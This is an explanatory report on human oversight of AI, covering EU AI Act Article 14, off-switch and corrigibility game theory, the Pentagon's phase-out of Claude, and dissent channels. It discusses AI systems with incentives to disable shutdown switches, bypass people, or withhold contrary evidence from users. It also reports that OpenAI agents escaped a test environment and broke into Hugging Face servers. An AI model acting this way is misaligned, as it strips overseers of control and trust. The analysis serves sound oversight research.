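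### Laux's institutionalised distrust

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2024) starts from research suggesting that overseers are unreliable because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. In democratic theory, voters trust a government partly because elections, courts and divided powers limit the damage when officials are incompetent or dishonest. Laux suggests that AI oversight could use similar protections.

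The EDPS summarises six principles that follow from this. Organisations should justify using a system at all, rotate the people who supervise it, and involve more than one person or body in oversight. Each overseer's mandate should be narrow, people affected should be able to go to court, and organisations should publish how well their oversight performs in tests.

Publishing test results seems most useful for the city in the example. If reviewers caught only 10 of 50 planted errors, residents would know that the human check was weak before anyone lost power. Rotation has a drawback, since Petrov and the Allegheny call workers caught errors partly because they knew their systems or records well. Laux's proposal fits auditors and review panels better than frontline staff, who need time to gain that knowledge.

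### The case for Article 14

Article 14 has to cover lifts, exam grading and benefit claims, so it could hardly specify a review time or a screen layout. Its defenders can argue that a general law should place basic design duties on the company best able to build a usable override and leave the details to technical standards, as Article 14 does. Without it, a deployer could buy software that gives its staff no way to reject an output and then blame them for the results.

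Standards would give the duties practical force. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then publishes. Such a standard could require planted errors to test whether overseers notice them. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and telling staff whether they caught them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence improves.

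This defence depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a *Human oversight guideline*, but national guidance does not bring the same presumption of compliance.

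Enforcement will be difficult even with standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls defining "effective" oversight an unsolved challenge. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a single bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as hundreds of approvals only seconds apart.

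### Retaliation and whistleblower law

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 prohibits an employer from punishing an overseer. A lawyer could argue that someone who loses a job for using an override never had the "necessary authority", but the text does not settle this. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) reproduces a clause that lets member states pass stronger protections for workers, so a country could ban employers from punishing overrides.

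The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 fills part of the gap. It protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through work, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act. An employer may not respond with dismissal, demotion or a poor appraisal. If a worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation and the employer must prove it had other good reasons. This rule is much easier for a worker to use than the "solely based on" test in California's vetoed bill.

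However, the directive protects reports of a breach, and rejecting a recommendation is not a report. It would not protect the caseworker who approves the man's aid against the system's advice if the city objected. A report that the city gave its reviewers no real authority would qualify, but only once Article 26 applies to the system. Even then, the city could take up to three months after acknowledging the report to give feedback.

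## The off-switch game and the limits of a kill switch

The stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is useful only if pressing it works. A capable AI system might interfere with its own button, so researchers have tried to work out how to build one that has no reason to. Their models describe machines that act by themselves, though some of the reasoning also applies to systems that only give advice. An organisation may also rely on an advisory system too heavily to switch it off quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's model Claude.

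### The off-switch game

A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being shut down. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it's turned off, so disabling its off switch helps it complete the task. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

In their game, a robot is considering one action, whose value to a person is *U*. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

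- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth *U*
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off

A person who judges perfectly will allow the action only if *U* is positive. Waiting therefore yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, which is max(*U*, 0). A robot that doesn't ask has to go by its average estimate, written E[*U*], and either act or switch off. Waiting is never worse:

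E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

This holds because max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as both *U* and 0 in every case, so its average must be too.

Suppose that *U* is +10 with a chance of 0.7 and −20 with a chance of 0.3.

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Switching off: 0
- Waiting: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 6 by waiting because the person blocks the bad action. The planner who waited to learn the redwood forest's value gained in the same way, but here the information comes from the person's decision. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, the decision would give the robot no information and waiting would be worth only 0.5.

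### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, both by blocking good actions and by allowing bad ones. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

which is better than acting as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. In this example the robot should consult even someone who is wrong 40% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the person allows the action is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, the person wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting is worth about 4.4. It is plausible that people make fewer mistakes at higher stakes when they can see the stakes, but at Minab the wrong label hid them.

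The game also assumes that asking does not lower the payoff. In the example, if the delay lowered the payoff by more than 6, acting would be better than waiting, even for a perfect judge.

### Why a certain machine gains nothing by waiting

If the robot is certain that *U* is 10, it expects 10 whether it acts or waits for a perfect judge, because the person's decision gives it no new information. If the person might wrongly refuse, waiting is worth less than acting. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's confidence changes.

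| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who errs 10% of the time | Acting is better if the judge's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But the robot calculates whether to defer using its own estimate, which may be unjustified. A machine as overconfident as the missile-warning model that learned the wrong base rate would calculate almost no benefit from asking an officer.

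Designers can't solve this by making a machine doubt everything, because it would then be unable to identify actions worth proposing. The paper finds that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

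In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

### When the machine knows things the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that the robot may do better by bypassing the person, even if that person is perfectly rational and wants the same outcome.

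In their example, a person wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
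| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The four outcomes are then +3, −1, 0 and +5, which average 7/4. The assistant bypasses the person half the time because running legacy code loses at most 1.

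The person can make the best decision in all four cases if the assistant first states which type of code it has. The average then rises to 2, and the assistant can ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, leaving every decision to the person is among the best strategies.

Partial improvements in the person's information can have the opposite effect. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks for approval when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but asks less often when the person knows the full number. A request for approval now signals that the code is of the more dangerous type, and that signal would be lost if the assistant asked every time. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person has less control.

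These results assume a single decision, free human feedback and a shared goal. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such examples arise in practice.

### Applying the model to an adviser

An advisory system chooses what the person sees, but it can't disable a switch and act. Neither version of the game models such a system, so what follows extends the game by inference.

Showing the person all the relevant evidence corresponds to waiting for a decision, while showing only the evidence for the recommendation corresponds to acting, because people usually approve an action when they see nothing against it. In the worked example, showing one-sided evidence is worth 1 if it always wins approval, and showing full evidence is worth 7 − 13*e*. A suitably uncertain adviser that aimed at the person's good would do better to include the evidence against its recommendation. An adviser that was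 certain would gain nothing by including it, and would do better to leave it out if it expected the person to make mistakes.

Garber and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a person draws no conclusion from the fact that the AI has asked for approval. More information can lead such a person to worse outcomes, so the AI could have an incentive to show them less.

Withholding evidence also makes people worse judges, as with the surgeon who sees only "93%". An adviser that learned from the surgeon's record would then raise its estimate of *e*, strengthening the case for withholding evidence again. The hospital would still have a human in the loop, and its records would show that the surgeon approved every operation.

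An adviser has to leave out some information, because no surgeon can read every data point behind a score. The game-theoretic models also describe ideal agents with known objectives, so we can't infer from them how Claude or GPT-4 behaves. If developers had rewarded an adviser whenever users accepted its recommendations, its objective would differ from that of the robot in the game. Showing users contrary evidence would then work against the adviser's objective, however uncertain it was. A hospital could check for this by giving a second surgeon the original records without the adviser's selection and comparing the two surgeons' decisions.

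### Building a system that neither resists nor seeks shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. The paper sets five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, not try to prevent the press, not try to cause it, build only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise do its normal job.

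The second and third conditions push the reward for shutting down in opposite directions. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from continuing its job. If its designers award 4 points for shutting down, it can gain up to 6 by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button. If they award 15, it can gain up to 5 by getting people to press it, and the easiest way to do that may be to do something harmful.

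An award of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but the value of carrying on changes as the agent works. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a method called utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = E[normal score | button not pressed] − E[shutdown score | button pressed]

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. It shuts down on command, but the method still fails in two ways.

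One failure is that the agent may not maintain the switch. For example, an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site won't do the little extra work needed to make the machines respond to the shutdown button, because the correction compensates it for any loss that an incomplete shutdown would cause.

The other comes from the agent planning as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it considers only the cases without a press, which are all heads, and so values this plan at 10. It therefore has an incentive to get itself shut down whenever things go badly.

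The off-switch game seems to avoid these problems, since an uncertain robot gains from leaving the decision to a person. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the designers make a mistake in how the machine learns what is good. In the game's terms, the robot would then be uncertain about the wrong *U*. For example, a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug satisfies them most and study the question carefully, but it would still resist people who wanted to stop it drugging anyone.

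*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the more radical option of making shutdown the system's goal. If such a system learned to escape human control, it would use that ability to turn itself off, which would also warn its developers. The paper argues that the danger of the system manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues thought.

Soares and colleagues call their agents toy models and don't expect anyone to install these particular buttons. They also point out that "shut down" can be hard to define when a system is in the middle of a task. If it is controlling cranes, stopping at once may endanger people nearby, but finishing safely may require parts of it to run for hours or days.

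### What switching off an adviser achieves

Switching off an AI adviser prevents further recommendations but does not withdraw earlier ones, which may already be in a surgical schedule, a target list or a signed order. By the time American aircraft took off to intercept the Chinese ship, the chatbot's claim was in an intelligence report, and disabling the chatbot would not have recalled the aircraft.

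A useful kill switch for an AI adviser needs a record of which pending decisions relied on its output. Suppose a hospital discovers that its model misreads one type of tissue, and that surgeons have scheduled 40 operations partly on its advice. If they have already performed 12, the hospital can still protect the other 28 patients from a mistaken operation, but only if it can identify them and postpone surgery while pathologists re-examine the slides.

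People also need a way to decide without the system. If a hospital receives 100 scans a day and its staff can read only 60 without the model, it will have 200 unread scans after five days. Some of those patients may come to serious harm while they wait. Managers who foresee this will hesitate to withdraw the model even when they have good reason to distrust it.

An organization may also withdraw a faulty AI system but keep the same workload targets. Staff who must still review 100 scans would then have 40% less time for each than they need, and might make more mistakes than the system did. If actions can safely wait, such as strikes on fixed buildings, it is better to approve fewer of them until the system is back or staff have another method.

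### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The American military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude was part of Maven, the targeting platform used in the Iran war.

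The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for phasing Claude out. The government also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously applied to foreign companies such as Huawei.

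A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, but only for critical activities with "no viable alternative".

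Claude was still in use after the August deadline. On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people familiar with the matter who said the military was using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran as late as the week before the announcement.

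Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had predicted some of the difficulty. He told CNBC that Claude was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop", according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are not "plug and play".

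### The Pentagon's account and Anthropic's

The Pentagon saw the restrictions as interference by a supplier. In a statement quoted in KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), it accused the company of trying to "insert itself into the chain of command" and putting troops at risk. Michael argued that Anthropic's policy preferences were built into the model and could make it ineffective for military use. Officials also considered written limits unnecessary because the law already prohibits mass surveillance of Americans and Pentagon policy restricts autonomous weapons. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon offered to acknowledge those rules in writing.

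Anthropic rejected the offer because it believed the accompanying legal language would let the military disregard the limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was not precise enough for weapons that select targets without human input and that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. He said the two exceptions limited broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operations. The company also accused the government of punishing it for its opinions.

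The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Anthropic told an appeals court that it can't manipulate the model once it is running on classified military networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). If that is right, the company has no hidden kill switch to use against the military, but it also couldn't withdraw a faulty model without persuading the Pentagon to act.

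### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing that the government had issued two designations under different laws, so the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

In March, California District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. Lin (2026) specified that the order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. In August she ruled for Anthropic. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim" and notes that the measures had also barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

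The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, as Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

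At the May hearing, Katsas called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those descriptions would fit rival models about as well, so the case for excluding Anthropic in particular depends mainly on distrust of the company.

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude, while the California ruling against the wider measures also stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists it as still open in November.

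### What the delay says about dependence

The seven months between order and removal are only a rough guide to how hard Claude was to remove. The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon missed its deadline. Technical integration is one likely reason, but the country was also at war, and a former official recalled concern about moving to other tools, including OpenAI's. Some staff may have preferred Claude. The dispute was also about contract terms. If officials had instead found that Claude was inventing targets, they might have disabled it within hours and accepted the disruption.

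Neither side wanted an abrupt stop in February. The government allowed six months, and Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations. A commander who found a dangerous fault during those operations would have faced the same pressure to keep the system running.

The defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected little disruption from dropping Claude because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Keeping a second supplier takes money and staff time but makes it easier to withdraw a faulty model, though it helps less if both models make the same mistake. The Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI while it was phasing out Claude, so the episode didn't show whether its analysts could still do the work without any language model. An organisation could test that by having staff handle a random sample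 of cases without AI on an ordinary day and recording how long they take and how many errors they make.

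## Protected dissent in government agencies and AI companies

Most people who work with an AI system can't switch it off, but they may be able to object to how others use it. Three American agencies set up formal routes for expert objections long before AI advisers existed: the State Department in 1971, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and NASA after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Staff at AI companies have newer and narrower protections, which became a public issue in October 2026 when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

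### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Secretary of State William Rogers created the State Department's Dissent Channel after complaints that the department had ignored or suppressed doubts about the Vietnam War. American citizens who work for the department can use it to criticise a policy when the usual routes don't allow a full and timely hearing. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary, must acknowledge a message within two days and reply within 30 to 60 days. Department rules forbid reprisals against people who use the channel.

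The channel's most famous message came in its first year, when Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, condemned American support for Pakistan's ruler, Yahya Khan, whose army was killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Another 28 diplomats supported the cable. It reached President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who could have acted on it, but they cared more about using Yahya Khan as a secret go-between with China. They did not change course, and Blood lost his post.

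Estimates of how often diplomats use the State Department's Dissent Channel range from about three to ten cables a year, and the number depends on who is in charge. Diplomats sent 28 in 1977, under President Jimmy Carter, but only five in 1982, when many thought Ronald Reagan's administration did not want to hear from them. In 2017 about 1,000 people signed a cable against President Donald Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should get with the programme or go.

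The rule against reprisals has not always worked. In 1994 four diplomats in Dublin objected to their ambassador's support for a visa for the Irish republican leader Gerry Adams. Two of them then received damaging appraisals, and the department's inspector general concluded that the ambassador had retaliated.

It is hard to find policies that the State Department's Dissent Channel changed. Some people credit a 1992 cable on Bosnia with helping to bring about the Dayton peace agreement, but much else happened in the three years between them. In July 2021, diplomats in Kabul warned that the Afghan government might collapse. It fell about a month later, before the September deadline for a reply. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found few public successes for dissent channels at any of the agencies it studied. Many employees called the channels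 a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some who had used them reported none.

The channel remains open in 2026, but its independence looks doubtful. International Business Times UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026) reports that Jeremy Lewin left as director of policy planning in late October. Lewin had earlier worked on dismantling the aid agency USAID. While he was director, his staff would have answered any diplomat who used the channel to criticise the dismantling.

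### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion process

The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power, goes further than the State Department by having other experts examine the objection. An employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) against a position the agency has already adopted. The agency's directive sets out a six-step process (NRC, 2023).

1. The employee normally raises the matter with managers first, then submits a form describing the agency's position, the objection and the likely consequences of ignoring it. The employee can also nominate panel members.
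2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 seeking an informal settlement.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one of the employee's nominees if there are any. The chair can't be the employee's supervisor, and members should not have helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel studies the records, interviews people and reports within 75 business days.
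5. A senior manager, usually the head of the office that produced the disputed document, gives a written decision with reasons within 30 business days. The panel's recommendations are not binding.
6. The employee has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director, who aims to finish within 77.

The agency aims to reach its first decision within 135 business days. With an appeal, the process takes up to 227 business days, or about eleven months. Managers are supposed to act sooner if an objection suggests an immediate danger to the public, but no step automatically suspends the disputed decision.

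One case took longer, nearly eight months from filing to decision. In October 2008 an NRC employee objected to how the agency planned to close an inquiry into whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after an accident. NRC records show that the agency named a panel four weeks later, the panel reported in March 2009, and the decision followed in late May. The file also contains an appeal document dated July.

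The panel is more independent than the manager who decides, since that manager often runs the office being challenged. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that the employee's nominee will always be in a minority on the panel. A manager who rejects a panel's advice must still explain why in writing, and the file may become public.

Employees who disagree with a draft can use a separate procedure, non-concurrence, before the agency commits itself. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reports that a manager could still sign the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection if there was a "compelling reason".

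### Evidence of reprisal at the NRC

DPOs are rare. The NRC slide presentation *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* charts them on a scale that ends at ten a year. Most of the evidence on reprisal therefore concerns non-concurrence or the agency's general climate.

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that in a 2013 survey on non-concurrence, 75% of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work, and 32% thought managers had fully considered their views. The respondents were a small group describing their own treatment. An earlier inspector general audit confirmed that some people's ratings had fallen after they objected, but could not establish that the objection was the cause.

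The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an internal study of the wider climate for dissent. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. Yet in 2015 about a third of staff believed that using either procedure harmed a career, and about half didn't know whether it did. The study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but warned that people who suffer reprisal may not report it.

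The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blacked out the answers of people who had used its Differing Professional Opinion process because so few had replied that readers might have identified them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that everyone who responded in 2016 described a negative consequence, though there may have been only one respondent. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was following up the study.

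Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. People who had filed objections mostly thought the procedures were ineffective, while the managers who ruled on the objections mostly thought the procedures took too much staff time. The agency's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow but did not cover other complaints, such as doubts about the reviewers' independence.

### How engineers' doubts failed to save Columbia

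Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. Less than 90 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam fell from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done, so they made three separate requests for pictures from military satellites or telescopes. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody and stopped the effort.

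Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, whose developers had calibrated it on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage, much as commanders set aside the alerts before the Minab strike.

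Investigators found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA would normally demand proof that it was safe. The engineers needed the pictures to prove it was unsafe, but managers would not request them without proof.

The invented figures from the first section suggest how low the threshold for a check can be. On those figures, a review saves 160 on average when the action is wrong, loses 0.5 when it is sound, and costs 1 either way. It is worthwhile when the chance *p* that the action is wrong satisfies

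160*p* > 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must exceed about 0.9%. An engineer with a specific worry will often meet that standard long before they can prove anything.

The pictures might have led to a rescue. A study for the investigators concluded that NASA could perhaps have sent the shuttle Atlantis to collect the crew, at considerable risk, if it had understood the damage early in the 16-day mission.

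### NASA's technical authority and formal dissent

After the accident, NASA gave some engineers and safety specialists a technical authority separate from that of the managers responsible for a mission's budget and schedule. According to a NASA slide presentation, this authority belongs to the offices of the chief engineer, safety and mission assurance, and the chief health and medical officer. When a safety risk remains, a technical authority must agree that it is acceptable, the manager must accept it, and the people exposed to it, such as astronauts, must consent.

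At NASA, someone who disagrees with a decision can either put the disagreement on record and support the decision, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides set out the facts they agree on and their separate positions, then take them to the next level of management. The dispute can go up to NASA's administrator. Managers should wait for an answer where possible, but they can proceed at risk if they think this is best for the project. In 2020 NASA replaced the term "Dissenting Opinion" with "Formal Dissent" and introduced a faster path to the agency's leadership.

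In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show who was right about the risk, since even a dangerous launch usually succeeds. The objections did, however, reach Griffin before the launch, and nothing similar had happened with Columbia.

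### Objecting within hours or minutes

| | State Department | NRC | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reply in 30–60 days | 135 business days, plus up to 92 for an appeal | Can be immediate if a technical authority is present; faster path for formal dissent |
| Independence | The secretary's own policy staff reply | A separate panel reviews, but the office under challenge usually decides | Technical authorities work outside the project's management |
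| Duty to answer | Yes | Yes, in writing and with reasons | Yes, at successive levels |
| Power to halt action | None | None automatically | Can withhold agreement on a safety risk; managers may sometimes proceed during a dispute |
| Protection | Rule against reprisal | Rule against reprisal, with several places to complain | Separate chain of command for technical authorities |

Only NASA's arrangement could work within hours, because a technical authority already knows the system, takes part in the decision and can immediately refuse agreement. The equivalent in a targeting headquarters would be an intelligence specialist who is outside the operation's chain of command and must agree before the commander can order a strike.

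When people have only minutes, as Petrov did, a single call to a superior may use up most of the time. An objection then works only if the objector can impose a pause or a rule written beforehand requires one. Since delay can also kill, organisations have to decide in advance which actions can wait.

The slower procedures are still useful when a decision has a long history. The period between the analyst's lost note about the Minab school and the strike was more than six times as long as the NRC's whole process, including an appeal. A panel is also better than a hurried meeting for considering a general objection, such as a claim that a model performs badly on one type of tissue.

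### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on monitoring OpenAI's models. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published its findings in late August, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni about a month later.

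OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. On 9 October it described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

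The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*, the three said such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at the company. They also feared OpenAI might use the case to end its work with independent auditors.

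Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing something they considered necessary for safety, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of what they shared or with whom. OpenAI has good reason to have such rules, since details of a security breach can help future attackers. But the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged violation and chose the punishment, and it hasn't published the evidence. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, who are all part of the company or its governance. By contrast, an NRC employee could have complained to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency.

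The effect on other staff doesn't depend on which account is right. The NRC's internal study argued that perceived reprisal matters as much as actual reprisal, because stories about it spread and discourage other people. OpenAI employees know that three colleagues who worked with outsiders on safety lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. A cautious employee may therefore tell outside evaluators less.

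### Whistleblower law for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

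Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform directors and officers at least once a quarter. The burden of proof is the same as in the federal Right to Override Act, so an employee need only show that a report contributed to the punishment.

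SB 53 might not help in a dispute like OpenAI's. Its list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so a researcher who takes a concern to one may have to rely on a contract or company policy for protection. The law's high threshold for danger could also exclude a warning that a model is gradually becoming harder to monitor. The law doesn't cover an intelligence analyst who uses a model but doesn't work for its developer, and clinicians depend on the separate retaliation rules for hospitals.

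The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect reports of AI security weaknesses or of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Workers could report to regulators, Congress or their employer, and an employment contract could not remove these rights. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

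### Whether protected channels absorb dissent

Critics argue that objections filed through a formal channel can disappear. In The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*, former diplomat Elizabeth Shackelford compares the State Department's dissent channel to a shredder. The article also cites POGO's finding that replies often don't address the merits of the dissent. Such a channel could be worse than none, because an expert who has filed an objection may feel they have done all they can, while leaders can say they listened to everyone.

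In 2003, the US State Department refused to give Wayne Merry a copy of a dissent cable he had sent as a diplomat in Russia in 1994. The department argued that releasing such messages, even to their authors, would discourage people from using its dissent channel.

The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Such a hearing may be good for staff, but if it never changes a decision, it doesn't help a patient or the people inside a building on a target list.

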